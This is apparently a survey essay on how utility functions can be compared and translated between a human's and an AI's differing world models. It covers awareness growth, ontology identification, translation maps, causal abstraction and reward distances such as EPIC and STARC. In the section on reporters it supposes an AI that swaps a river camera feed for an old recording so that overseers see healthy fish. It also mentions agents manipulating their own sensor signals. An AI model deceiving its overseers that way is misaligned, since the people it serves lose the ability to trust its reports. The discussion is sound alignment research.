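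A second observation doesn't settle the split if the human has never thought about nitrate. After the dosing, only 57% of the probability of "fish healthy" has low nitrate, so the three splits imply values of 1, 0.63 and 4.29 for "fish healthy". If we knew how much the human valued healthy fish in both rivers, we could solve two equations for x and y. But such a person has no reason to value healthy fish differently in the two rivers, and would report 1 both times. Those reports fit the constant extension, but we still wouldn't know what the person would want if they knew about nitrate.

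### How utilities change with awareness

In Dietrich's model of changing awareness, each *context* has its own set of outcomes, its own set of states of nature, and a preference ordering for the agent over acts, which assign outcomes to states. Both outcomes and states can leave possibilities out or be too coarse. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant might never think of a tsunami, or might think of one without considering which direction it could come from.

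Six axioms, adapted from Savage's, link the contexts. Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies them exactly when it maximises expected utility in every context and revises its utilities and probabilities by three rules. With only one context, the result is Savage's theorem.

Under the first rule, outcomes that appear in both the old and new contexts keep their utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, so the ratios between differences in utility stay the same. An agent breaks the rule if it sets each outcome's utility to its position in a list. Three outcomes with utilities 1, 2 and 3 would then get 1, 2 and 4 when the agent thinks of another outcome between the last two. The rule follows from the axioms because the agent must rank acts the same way in every context where it can conceive of them.

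Under the second rule, the probabilities of surviving events change proportionally. If rain was twice as likely as snow before the agent thought of mist, it must still be twice as likely afterwards. The axiom behind this extends Savage's sure-thing principle across contexts. If two acts have the same outcome whenever it isn't raining, the agent's choice between them should not depend on how finely it divides the states without rain.

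The third rule requires the probabilities of some events to stay the same however the agent describes those events. For example, the agent need not think about the tenth toss of a coin, but whenever it does, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. There must be enough such events to divide the possibilities into pieces with probabilities as small as one likes. This condition replaces Savage's requirement that the agent already have infinitely many states in mind.

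Dietrich shows that it is not always possible to choose a zero and unit in each context so that every outcome keeps the same utility throughout. Suppose an agent considers only four of six outcomes at a time, and always prefers b to a, d to c and f to e. In the first context it considers a, b, c and d, and the gap between a and b equals the gap between c and d. In the second it considers c, d, e and f, and the gap between c and d equals the gap between e and f. In the third it considers a, b, e and f, and the gap between e and f is twice the gap between a and b. Any two contexts share only two outcomes and rank them the same way, so the agent obeys the first rule. But if each outcome had the same utility in every context, the first two contexts would make all three gaps equal, which contradicts the third.

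An agent like this is coherent in every context but has no single utility function to compare with anyone else's. The conflict cannot arise if all the contexts share at least two outcomes, because these can fix the zero and unit everywhere. Someone eliciting a person's values through differently framed questions could therefore include the same two outcomes in each question. If the answers still didn't fit a common scale, the person would have broken the first rule.

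Dietrich treats the averaging rule as a further requirement, which only a "classical" agent meets. Without it, an agent can merge "very rich" and "moderately rich" into "rich" and value the merged outcome above both of its parts. The agent may no longer have the parts in mind, which would explain this seemingly irrational valuation. Dietrich doubts that the classical agent is realistic, and asks why someone who can weigh the finer outcomes correctly would fail to conceive of them. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the averaging rule to the human in the river example, because if the human has never thought about nitrate, the modeller is doing the averaging.

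### How a list of categories affects probabilities

The averaging rule needs probabilities for the parts, and these can also depend on how the category is described. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) gives the example of a consumer considering an insurance plan with a $500 deductible for surgery. A second plan lists a $500 deductible for laminotomies, a type of back operation, and a $500 deductible for other surgeries. Both plans provide the same cover, but the consumer may pay more for the second because it reminds them of an operation they had overlooked.

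In Ahn and Ergin's model, a person gives every event E a weight ν(E). When someone presents a list of events, the person's probability for each is its weight divided by the total weight of the list. An event's weight need not equal the sum of its parts' weights, so splitting an event can change its probability. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert listed three cases for two coin tosses (a head on the first toss, a head only on the second, and no heads) and weighted them equally, so he put the probability of at least one head at 2/3 instead of 3/4.

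A human could make the same mistake about the river. If the human weights "fish healthy" and "fish dying" equally, each has a probability of 1/2. If someone then splits only "fish healthy" by nitrate level and the human weights the three categories equally, the probability of healthy fish rises to 2/3. Under the constant extension, the human's expected utility also rises, although nothing in the river has changed. Ahn and Ergin assume that someone who compares two lists considers their coarsest common refinement, so merely showing the human the AI's categories could have a similar effect.

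Experimental evidence suggests that unfamiliarity makes the effect stronger. In a study by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen that Ahn and Ergin cite, business students at Duke University estimated the probabilities of various salary ranges for recent graduates. How finely the experimenters divided the ranges heavily influenced the students' estimates for Harvard Law School, but had much less influence on their estimates for their own programme. People judging an AI's categories are likely to be closer to the Harvard case.

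In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a stricter rule, under which an agent who discovers new possibilities keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian learning likewise keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities that remain after others are eliminated. Karni and Vierø build the set of states from the acts and consequences an agent knows about, with each state specifying the consequence of every act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act splits each of the original four states in two.

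Suppose the human gives healthy and dying fish a probability of 0.5 each, then realises that the river might dry up and have no fish. If this new possibility gets 0.2, the other two must get 0.4 each. When a discovery splits an old state, the probabilities of its parts must add up to the probability of the whole, which Karni and Vierø say distinguishes their theory from Ahn and Ergin's. Both theories keep the utilities fixed. According to Dietrich, neither theory lets the agent divide outcomes more finely, so neither covers the case that matters most for the river.

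Reverse Bayesianism also does not fully determine the revised probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. They propose an extra assumption to restrict these probabilities further. In the river example, reverse Bayesianism keeps the probability of healthy fish at 0.5 when the human learns about nitrate, but it does not determine how often healthy fish occur with low nitrate, so the human could rank the AI's categories in either order.

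### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a possibility can give you reason to change the old ratios. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them entering your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning you a surprise party. You now consider an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, which seems reasonable.

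The same can happen when a new distinction only splits old categories. You know that a cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then you realize that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before. Similarly, a human who learns that nitrate matters to rivers, and remembers the farms upstream, could reasonably become more pessimistic about the fish.

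Defenders of the rule could say that "thriller" no longer expresses the same proposition once you have thought about language difficulty, so the rule does not apply. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this makes the rule much less interesting, since it would no longer constrain beliefs that the agent naturally regards as unchanged. Another defence splits the change into growing awareness, which preserves the ratios, followed by ordinary learning, which may alter them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because no new evidence arrives between the two. They also consider a weaker principle, which requires only that the old probabilities stay the same conditional on the old range of possibilities. In the cinema case that range still covers everything, so this principle also forbids the change.

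Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no formal restriction can save the rule. She compares two cases. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, and you give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. If you give a probability of 0.2 to the singer being this other tenant, it seems natural to give Bob and the landlord 0.4 each, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

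In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you assign Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, the probability of the lion should fall to 0.3 and that of heads should stay at 0.5. The two cases have the same formal structure, with "landlord" corresponding to "heads", "tenant" to "tails" and "Bob" to "lion". But in the first case you should preserve the ratio between "landlord" and "Bob", and in the second the ratio between "heads" and "tails". No rule that depends only on the structure of your earlier probabilities can give both answers.

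Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that these cases show that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can properly state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism. On this view, a person who becomes aware of something draws finer distinctions among possibilities that were there all along. Steele and Stefánsson resist models with a catch-all category for whatever the agent has not thought of, because the agent could not say what it contains. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, looks for a norm in the arguments that philosophers use to justify ordinary Bayesian learning, and finds that they do not single out one norm for awareness growth.

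Mahtani's own explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to a large shared house would be only mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, but a close friend who had often stayed in a small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference must come from attitudes they already had. People may have similar dispositions about value. Someone who has never thought about nitrate but cares about safe drinking water already has a reason to value the parts of "fish healthy" differently, and a good explanation of nitrate could help them recognise it. Mahtani does not extend her account to radically new concepts, so it is less useful when an AI's category depends on one.

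## Translating a utility function when the agents share no list of states

Agents whose models share no states have no common refinement, so we need a *translation map*, a function (possibly probabilistic) from the states of one model to those of the other. Given a map φ from the AI's states to the human's, we can evaluate each of the AI's states by translating it and looking up the human's utility. The two agents agree in the strict sense if the resulting utilities match the AI's utility function up to a choice of zero and unit. Whether they agree therefore depends on φ, which the available evidence may not determine.

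### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise the expected value of u(X), where X is a set of latent variables in the person's own model of the world. The person can only estimate X, but wants u(X) to be high, not just their estimate of it. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People can also value the happiness of strangers they will never think about, because choosing well only requires working out how an action changes u, not calculating u in full.

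If an AI meant to help such a person plans with the person's model, it inherits that model's errors, but if it plans with its own, more accurate model, the inputs to u may not be defined. Asking the person for rankings doesn't solve this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds. The person ranks worlds with pictures of mass graves low, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no picture reveals them. The AI may conclude that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news. If the AI asks for rankings of its actions instead, the person has to predict what the actions would do. Some actions may not fit the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern person's model.

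Wentworth asks which latent variables in one model correspond to something in the world or in another model, and what they correspond to. "Tree" likely has a counterpart, because examining one tree tells us about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Later theorems give conditions under which such a match is certain. "Ghost" probably has no counterpart.

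### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification* is the task of finding, in whatever model an AI comes to use, the things its goal refers to. A standard example is the goal of turning as much matter as possible into diamond, which seems easy to define (carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms). Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI's model is a list of atoms, each with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms that bond to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

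The AI then discovers nuclear physics and adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. This model contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero whatever the AI does. A physicist would redefine carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, but would get that definition from understanding both theories, not from the utility function.

Forbidding the AI to change its model would not help. An AI that could only consider worlds of indivisible atoms would have to explain the evidence for nuclear physics some other way. It might conclude that a vast computer made of indivisible atoms was feeding it simulated results. It would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary world outside the computer.

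The physicist's definition also leaves open whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the old utility function doesn't determine the answer because the old model had no neutrons. The old category has split, as "fish healthy" did when the human learned about nitrate.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is several problems of different difficulty. Sometimes the new model only describes the same things in more detail. Sometimes one old category corresponds to quite different arrangements in the new model, and sometimes the two models are incommensurable. No single method is likely to handle all of these cases.

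### De Blanc's method

De Blanc says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal loses its meaning in a new model, and he proposes a way to resolve such a crisis. He first considers defining the agent's utility on its sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that values a signal may manipulate it.

His method instead uses the agent's sensors and actions to connect the two models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading. The matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, with one column for each current state. The matrix A gives the probability of each reading, with one column for each state. The old model, O₀, has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model, O₁, has T₁ˣ and A₁.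 Both models have the same possible actions and readings, but their states may have nothing in common.

The translation map φ gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function is the old one composed with φ:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t),

where s is a new state and the sum runs over the old states t. This has the same form as the averaging rule, except that the probabilities come from the translation map and not from either agent's beliefs about the world.

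De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for labels, φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to an isomorphism. He expects the models to be nearly isomorphic in real cases, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

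To measure how close φ comes to this ideal, he adds a map from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should give the right sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the two maps together to minimise

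Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over columns. It is zero when Q gives the same probabilities as P, and large when Q gives a low probability to something P makes likely. (The published formula has an extra map in each of the two terms for readings. This must be a misprint, because it would treat sensor readings as states, and the paper's text describes the comparisons given here.)

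### From four cells to five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. Intuitively, it should still want to stand at the right end.

De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small change could improve. The best result from ten runs gave this φ:

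| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell is about equally likely to be either of the two old inner cells. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1 from left to right, so the translated function assigns 1 to the right end cell and 0 to every other cell, as it should.

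De Blanc remarks that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the ends, but an agent that starts in the new middle cell returns to it with a probability of only 0.276 and more often lands in one of the cells beside it. The old model also predicts badly from the middle cell. A step right from the middle of the real corridor always leads to cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

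The translation preserves this goal because it concerns a cell that both models represent well. It preserves other goals less well. If the agent had valued each step to the right equally, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new utilities would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The two middle steps would then be worth half as much as the others, although nothing in the new corridor distinguishes them. De Blanc's objective measures only how well the models predict each other, so an error about a state that matters greatly to the agent counts no more than the same error about one that doesn't matter at all.

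De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. If each model had 20 yes-or-no variables, it would have about a million states, and φ alone would have about a trillion entries. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the models divide time into steps of different lengths.

### The toggle switch

A better optimiser would not remove all the ambiguity. For example, suppose a switch has two positions, up and down, and one action, which flips it. The agent's sensors give the same reading in both positions. The old and new models both describe the switch this way, so they are isomorphic. The agent's old goal is for the switch to be up.

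Two possible translation maps are the identity, which matches up with up and down with down, and the swap, which matches up with down and down with up. Under either map, flipping the switch and then translating gives the same result as translating and then flipping. The readings also match, since there is only one. Both maps therefore score zero on de Blanc's objective, the best possible score. But the identity gives the new "up" a utility of 1, while the swap gives it 0. If another agent using the new model wants the switch up, the two agents agree completely under the identity and are opposed under the swap.

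De Blanc's desiderata don't determine which map to use. Both maps are isomorphisms, and the requirement to ignore labels means we can't choose the identity just because the names match. Averaging the two maps would give both positions a utility of 0.5 and make the agent indifferent to the one thing it cared about.

More evidence can break the tie, but perhaps only by a small margin. Suppose a lamp is on 51% of the time when the switch is up and 49% of the time when it is down. The identity still scores zero, and the swap now scores about 0.003, using natural logarithms. But any gradual path from the swap to the identity passes through maps that score about 2.8 or worse, so a hill-climbing program that starts near the swap will stay there. The resulting map will fit almost perfectly but reverse the utilities. The local optima in the corridor experiment therefore matter, because a good score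 doesn't guarantee that the map preserves what the agent wants.

### Reporters that translate and reporters that simulate people

A similar ambiguity arises when developers train an AI to answer questions about the world. Suppose an AI manages the river and a person watches the river through a camera on the bank. The AI's model has states s′ and the person's model has states s. We want the AI to be a *translating reporter*, which works out the state in its own model, maps it to a state in the person's model with a translation map c, and answers from that state. But training could also produce a *human-simulating reporter*, which works out what the camera would show and answers as the person watching would.

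The human-simulating reporter also uses a translation map, though an indirect one:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

O and O′ give the observation that each state would produce, so c* gives the probabilities the human would assign to s after seeing what s′ would show on the camera. If the camera works, c and c* may always give the same answer. But if the AI replaces the live picture with an old recording of healthy fish while the real fish are dying, the translating reporter says the fish are not healthy and the human-simulating reporter says they are.

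If people write the training answers from what they see, nothing in the training data favours the translating reporter, and the data favours the human-simulating one where the camera footage misled them. Human simulation may also be easier to learn, because it requires only the human's model, while translation also requires a correspondence that could be very complicated. This is uncertain, since knowing the correspondence might make the human's model simpler to specify. Developers could make simulation harder by collecting more elaborate observations, but they would then have to understand what the new sensors were measuring.

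De Blanc's objective sometimes detects the indirect map. Suppose both models include the action of walking down to the bank. The map c* translates the faked scene into a state where the walk reveals healthy fish, but the AI's model predicts that it will reveal dying ones. The objective penalises c* for this difference. It imposes no such penalty if no available action would expose the recording.

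Lang and Forré explicitly model what the person believes. They define a *linear ontology translation* as a matrix Ψ that converts the strengths of one model's features into the strengths of the person's features, for every possible course of events. The translation is *belief-compatible* if the same matrix also converts that model's account of the person's beliefs into the person's actual beliefs, for every observation. They prove that if such a matrix exists, the model can represent both the person's judgements and true values, even if the model's user doesn't know the matrix.

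The person's feedback can then reveal those values, provided it is rich enough. In one example, a child, Alice, rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The model records how strongly she perceives four features in each story, which gives four equations with one solution: 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness, −1 for moral lessons and −2 for rule-breaking.

In another example, a person evaluates computer code and doesn't notice a security vulnerability. Their feedback is equally consistent with their real values and with a function that rewards vulnerabilities. If they also evaluate a second piece of code and notice its vulnerability, their feedback rules out that function, even though they still miss the first vulnerability. An AI with accurate information about what the evaluator noticed could learn the right values from partly mistaken feedback.

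This framework rules out the swap because both sets of features must describe the same courses of events. We therefore need to know already which event in one model corresponds to which event in the other. A shared video may establish that correspondence, but we can't assume it when the models have separate hidden states.

### Testing a map by intervening

A map can fit everything an agent observes and still give the wrong probabilities after someone intervenes. Translating "nitrate low" as "fish healthy" gives the correct overall frequency of healthy fish in the river's usual condition. After the dosing, the same translation gives healthy fish a probability of 0.80, while a human model that correctly described the chemical's effects would give 0.28.

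Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition. They consider two causal models of the same system, often one detailed and one coarse, and require them to agree about the effects of interventions. A map τ translates states, and a second map ω translates interventions. For every permitted intervention i, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model:

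τ(P_Lⁱ) = P_H^ω(i),

where P_L and P_H are the probabilities in the detailed and coarse models.

How strict the test is depends on which interventions it permits. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that two unrelated models can each pass as a translation of the other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one starting condition with positive probability. They propose stricter definitions, in which every state of the coarse model must have a counterpart in the detailed model and τ determines which interventions correspond. In the version they expect to be most useful, each coarse variable depends on a separate block of detailed variables.

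Some sensible translations fail the stricter tests. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples translates an object's velocity, height and mass into its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass doesn't correspond to any single change in the energies, because the effect depends on the velocity and height. The translation works if the permitted interventions set mass, velocity and height all at once.

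*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxes the basic condition so that the two routes need only nearly agree. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) extends the basic condition to require agreement across a set of environments, so that a map doesn't pass merely because someone tested it under favourable conditions.

None of this resolves the toggle switch example. Under the swap, "set the switch up" translates as "set the switch down", and both routes still give the same result. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, note that any one-to-one relabelling of states passes the basic test if the interventions are relabelled with it. They prove which relabellings are also certain to keep every concept in a separate block of variables. Those relabellings change the values within each block and then move the variables around,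 while keeping track of which block belongs to which concept.

Their simplest counterexample has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. A new description replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and keeps x₂ as y₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, and recovering x₁ requires both new variables, so the concepts no longer have separate blocks. The swap only relabels values within a single block, so it also passes this test. To rule it out, we would need to know independently that some action, such as pressing the top of the switch, means "up" in both models.

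A map with enough freedom can pass a test even when there is nothing to translate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They tested this with untrained language models on the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. They replaced parts of a network's internal state with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Their maps reached 100% accuracy, although the networks could not do the task.

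Passing the test is therefore evidence of a real correspondence only if the map is simple enough. Researchers who read concepts out of trained networks often use only linear maps. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also find no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

### Rescuing the utility function

All these methods look for a counterpart to each thing the agent values. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky advises that if X turns out to consist of its counterpart Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing the particles gives them no warm feeling, so they might conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that the universe contains nothing of value.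 Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that warmth was particle motion all along, and continue to prefer warm summers to cold winters.

This recommendation about values does not follow from physics. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who came to value particle motion, and neither would want to become like the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuitions of people who haven't yet decided. One way to consult them is to ask what someone would value if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to find it upsetting.

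The default is clear when the old concept has one counterpart in the new theory, but sometimes it has several. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether to value both counterparts. The choice is also difficult when the value is tied to a false theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. They could look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity, or return to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to particle motion. Yudkowsky finds the second option more appealing because the theory about caloric rested on a factual mistake. He leaves open how far to apply this reasoning. Many people's opposition to slavery, for example, drew historically on the belief that God created all souls equal, and discarding every moral view with such an origin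 could discard some of the best ones.

The main objection is that some concepts have no counterpart to inherit their value. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless" and gives the example of an agent told to find the sister of someone who has none. The better the agent's model becomes, the clearer it is that nothing in the world fits the goal. A wish for ghosts to be happy may be similar. A rescuer could replace it with respect for the dead or comfort for the living, but ghosts don't consist of either, so the default rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

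*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls. We could explain that the altruist doesn't really care about "souls" and introduce theories of moral status and welfare, but the altruist may walk away before we finish. We could also answer yes or no, depending on what we think the question means. The answer might be yes if it means the capacity to suffer and no if it means moral responsibility, but the altruist may never have distinguished the two. The best translation could then depend on which meaning the altruist would endorse after learning the difference, which is a fact about the altruist's values.

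*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a formal proposal for maps between the world models of different people and AI systems, argues that in general no map preserves every feature. Designers therefore have to choose which features to preserve and which errors to penalize. Their choice can determine whether two agents appear to agree. If the AI's model has no ghosts and the map drops them, the human's concern for ghosts adds the same constant to every state's utility and so doesn't affect the comparison. The human and the AI could then rank all the remaining states identically, even though the human would say the AI had ignored something important.

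## Measuring agreement once both utility functions share a domain

A common refinement or a translation map gives two utility functions the same inputs, but the functions will rarely match exactly. The next step is to measure how far apart they are and whether the difference matters. It usually matters because one agent may act on the other's behalf, so a good measure should predict how much one agent loses when someone maximises the other's utility.

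### What to ignore and what to predict

The ordinary distance between two utility functions, treated as lists of numbers, is an unreliable measure of agreement because it depends on each function's arbitrary zero and unit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that multiplying a function by a large enough positive number moves it as far as we like from the original without changing any preference. Conversely, 0.001u and −0.001u are very close together but represent opposite preferences.

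Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from numerical rewards, adds another difference to ignore. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition from state s to state s′ through action a. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value J is the expected sum of its rewards, where each step's reward is multiplied by one more factor of γ than the last. Because γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

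*Potential shaping* assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. The agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses the same amount on departure, so over a long run the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. For example, a designer might reward a sampling robot for each step towards the river and penalize it for each step away. This may help the robot learn faster without changing its best policy.

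We want to predict the first agent's loss, or *regret*. If the second agent likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁ and carries out π₂, the first agent's regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). When the AI doses the river instead of leaving it alone, the human's expected utility falls from 0.50 to 0.28, so the human's regret is 0.22. To judge whether that is a lot, we divide it by the gap in the human's expected utility between the best and worst available policies. If dosing the river and leaving it alone are the only two policies, that gap is also 0.22, so the relative regret is 1, the maximum.

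### The EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Researchers had usually evaluated a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaved, which can hide a disagreement. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while an AI prefers A to C and C to B. Both will head for A, but if A becomes unreachable, the AI will head for C, the user's least favourite state.

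EPIC compares the reward functions directly, in two steps. The first removes any potential shaping by replacing R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant.

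The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions, over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation doesn't depend on a utility function's zero point or unit. The distance D is 0 for functions that differ only in zero point, unit or shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated functions, and 1 for exact opposites.

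Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent with reward function R has to accept the other agent's optimal policy, its regret is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K must be at least as large as the biggest factor by which either agent's optimal policy makes a transition more likely than it is under the coverage distribution. The bound applies even in untested environments, but it is weak if optimisation makes a rare transition common. In the river, dosing raises the probability of dying fish with low nitrate from 0.05 to 0.64, a factor of 12.8.

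A small EPIC distance therefore limits regret, but a large one doesn't mean regret will be high. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance could guarantee high regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is zero.

### The STARC distances

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-wrote, finds this guarantee inadequate. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same total reward, for instance if the large rewards come from transitions that every policy makes equally often. The bound then doesn't rule out the agent choosing the worst policy. *STARC* also proves that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

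Their alternative is a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, each defined for a particular environment. It has three steps:

1. Put each reward function into a standard form. This removes potential shaping and also averages the reward over the states that may follow each action, since a payment of 1 for certain and a payment of 2 on a coin toss rank policies the same way. One method is to choose any fixed policy π, calculate the expected future reward V(s) from each state under π, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′.
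2. Divide each result by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that the unit no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

A STARC distance d is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case relative regret lies between L·d and U·d, where L and U are positive constants for the environment. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret, and any other distance with both bounds must match STARC up to constant factors. How small the distance must be to keep regret acceptably low depends on those constants.

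In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The results were less precise in a simulated reaching task, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimates ranked four reward functions correctly by their distance from the true one, but gave a distance of 0.90 instead of 0 for a function that differed only by shaping.

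EPIC and STARC are still the main reference points. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents them, along with one other distance, as the way to compare reward functions directly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses a practical weakness in these methods. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, so EPIC's averages require rewards that nobody has observed. STARC's future-reward calculations can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. The paper adds further averages to EPIC's first step to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. In its experiments, the new distance was better at recognising reward functions that came from the same agent.

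### The distance between the human and the AI

The river example has no sequence of steps, so there is no shaping to remove and we can apply the correlation distance directly. Under the constant extension, the human's utilities for the four cells are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the AI's are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

| Weights on the cells | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Usual probabilities | 0.80 | 0.32 |
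| Probabilities after the AI optimises | −0.36 | 0.82 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.71 |

The human would decide whether to let the AI act while the river is in its usual state, and an auditor who calculated the distance between the two agents' utility functions then would find it fairly small.

Equal weights give the one-shot counterpart of a STARC distance, if we standardise each function by subtracting its mean. The figure of 0.71 doesn't depend on the river's condition, and it reflects a serious risk. If the AI could bring about any cell, it might choose the human's worst outcome, because it is indifferent between healthy and dying fish when nitrate is low.

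All three figures also depend on the constant extension. Suppose the human values healthy fish at 0 when nitrate is low and at 10 when it is high. These values fit the human's original preferences equally well under the averaging rule, but they change the correlation in the usual river to −0.23 and the distance to 0.78.

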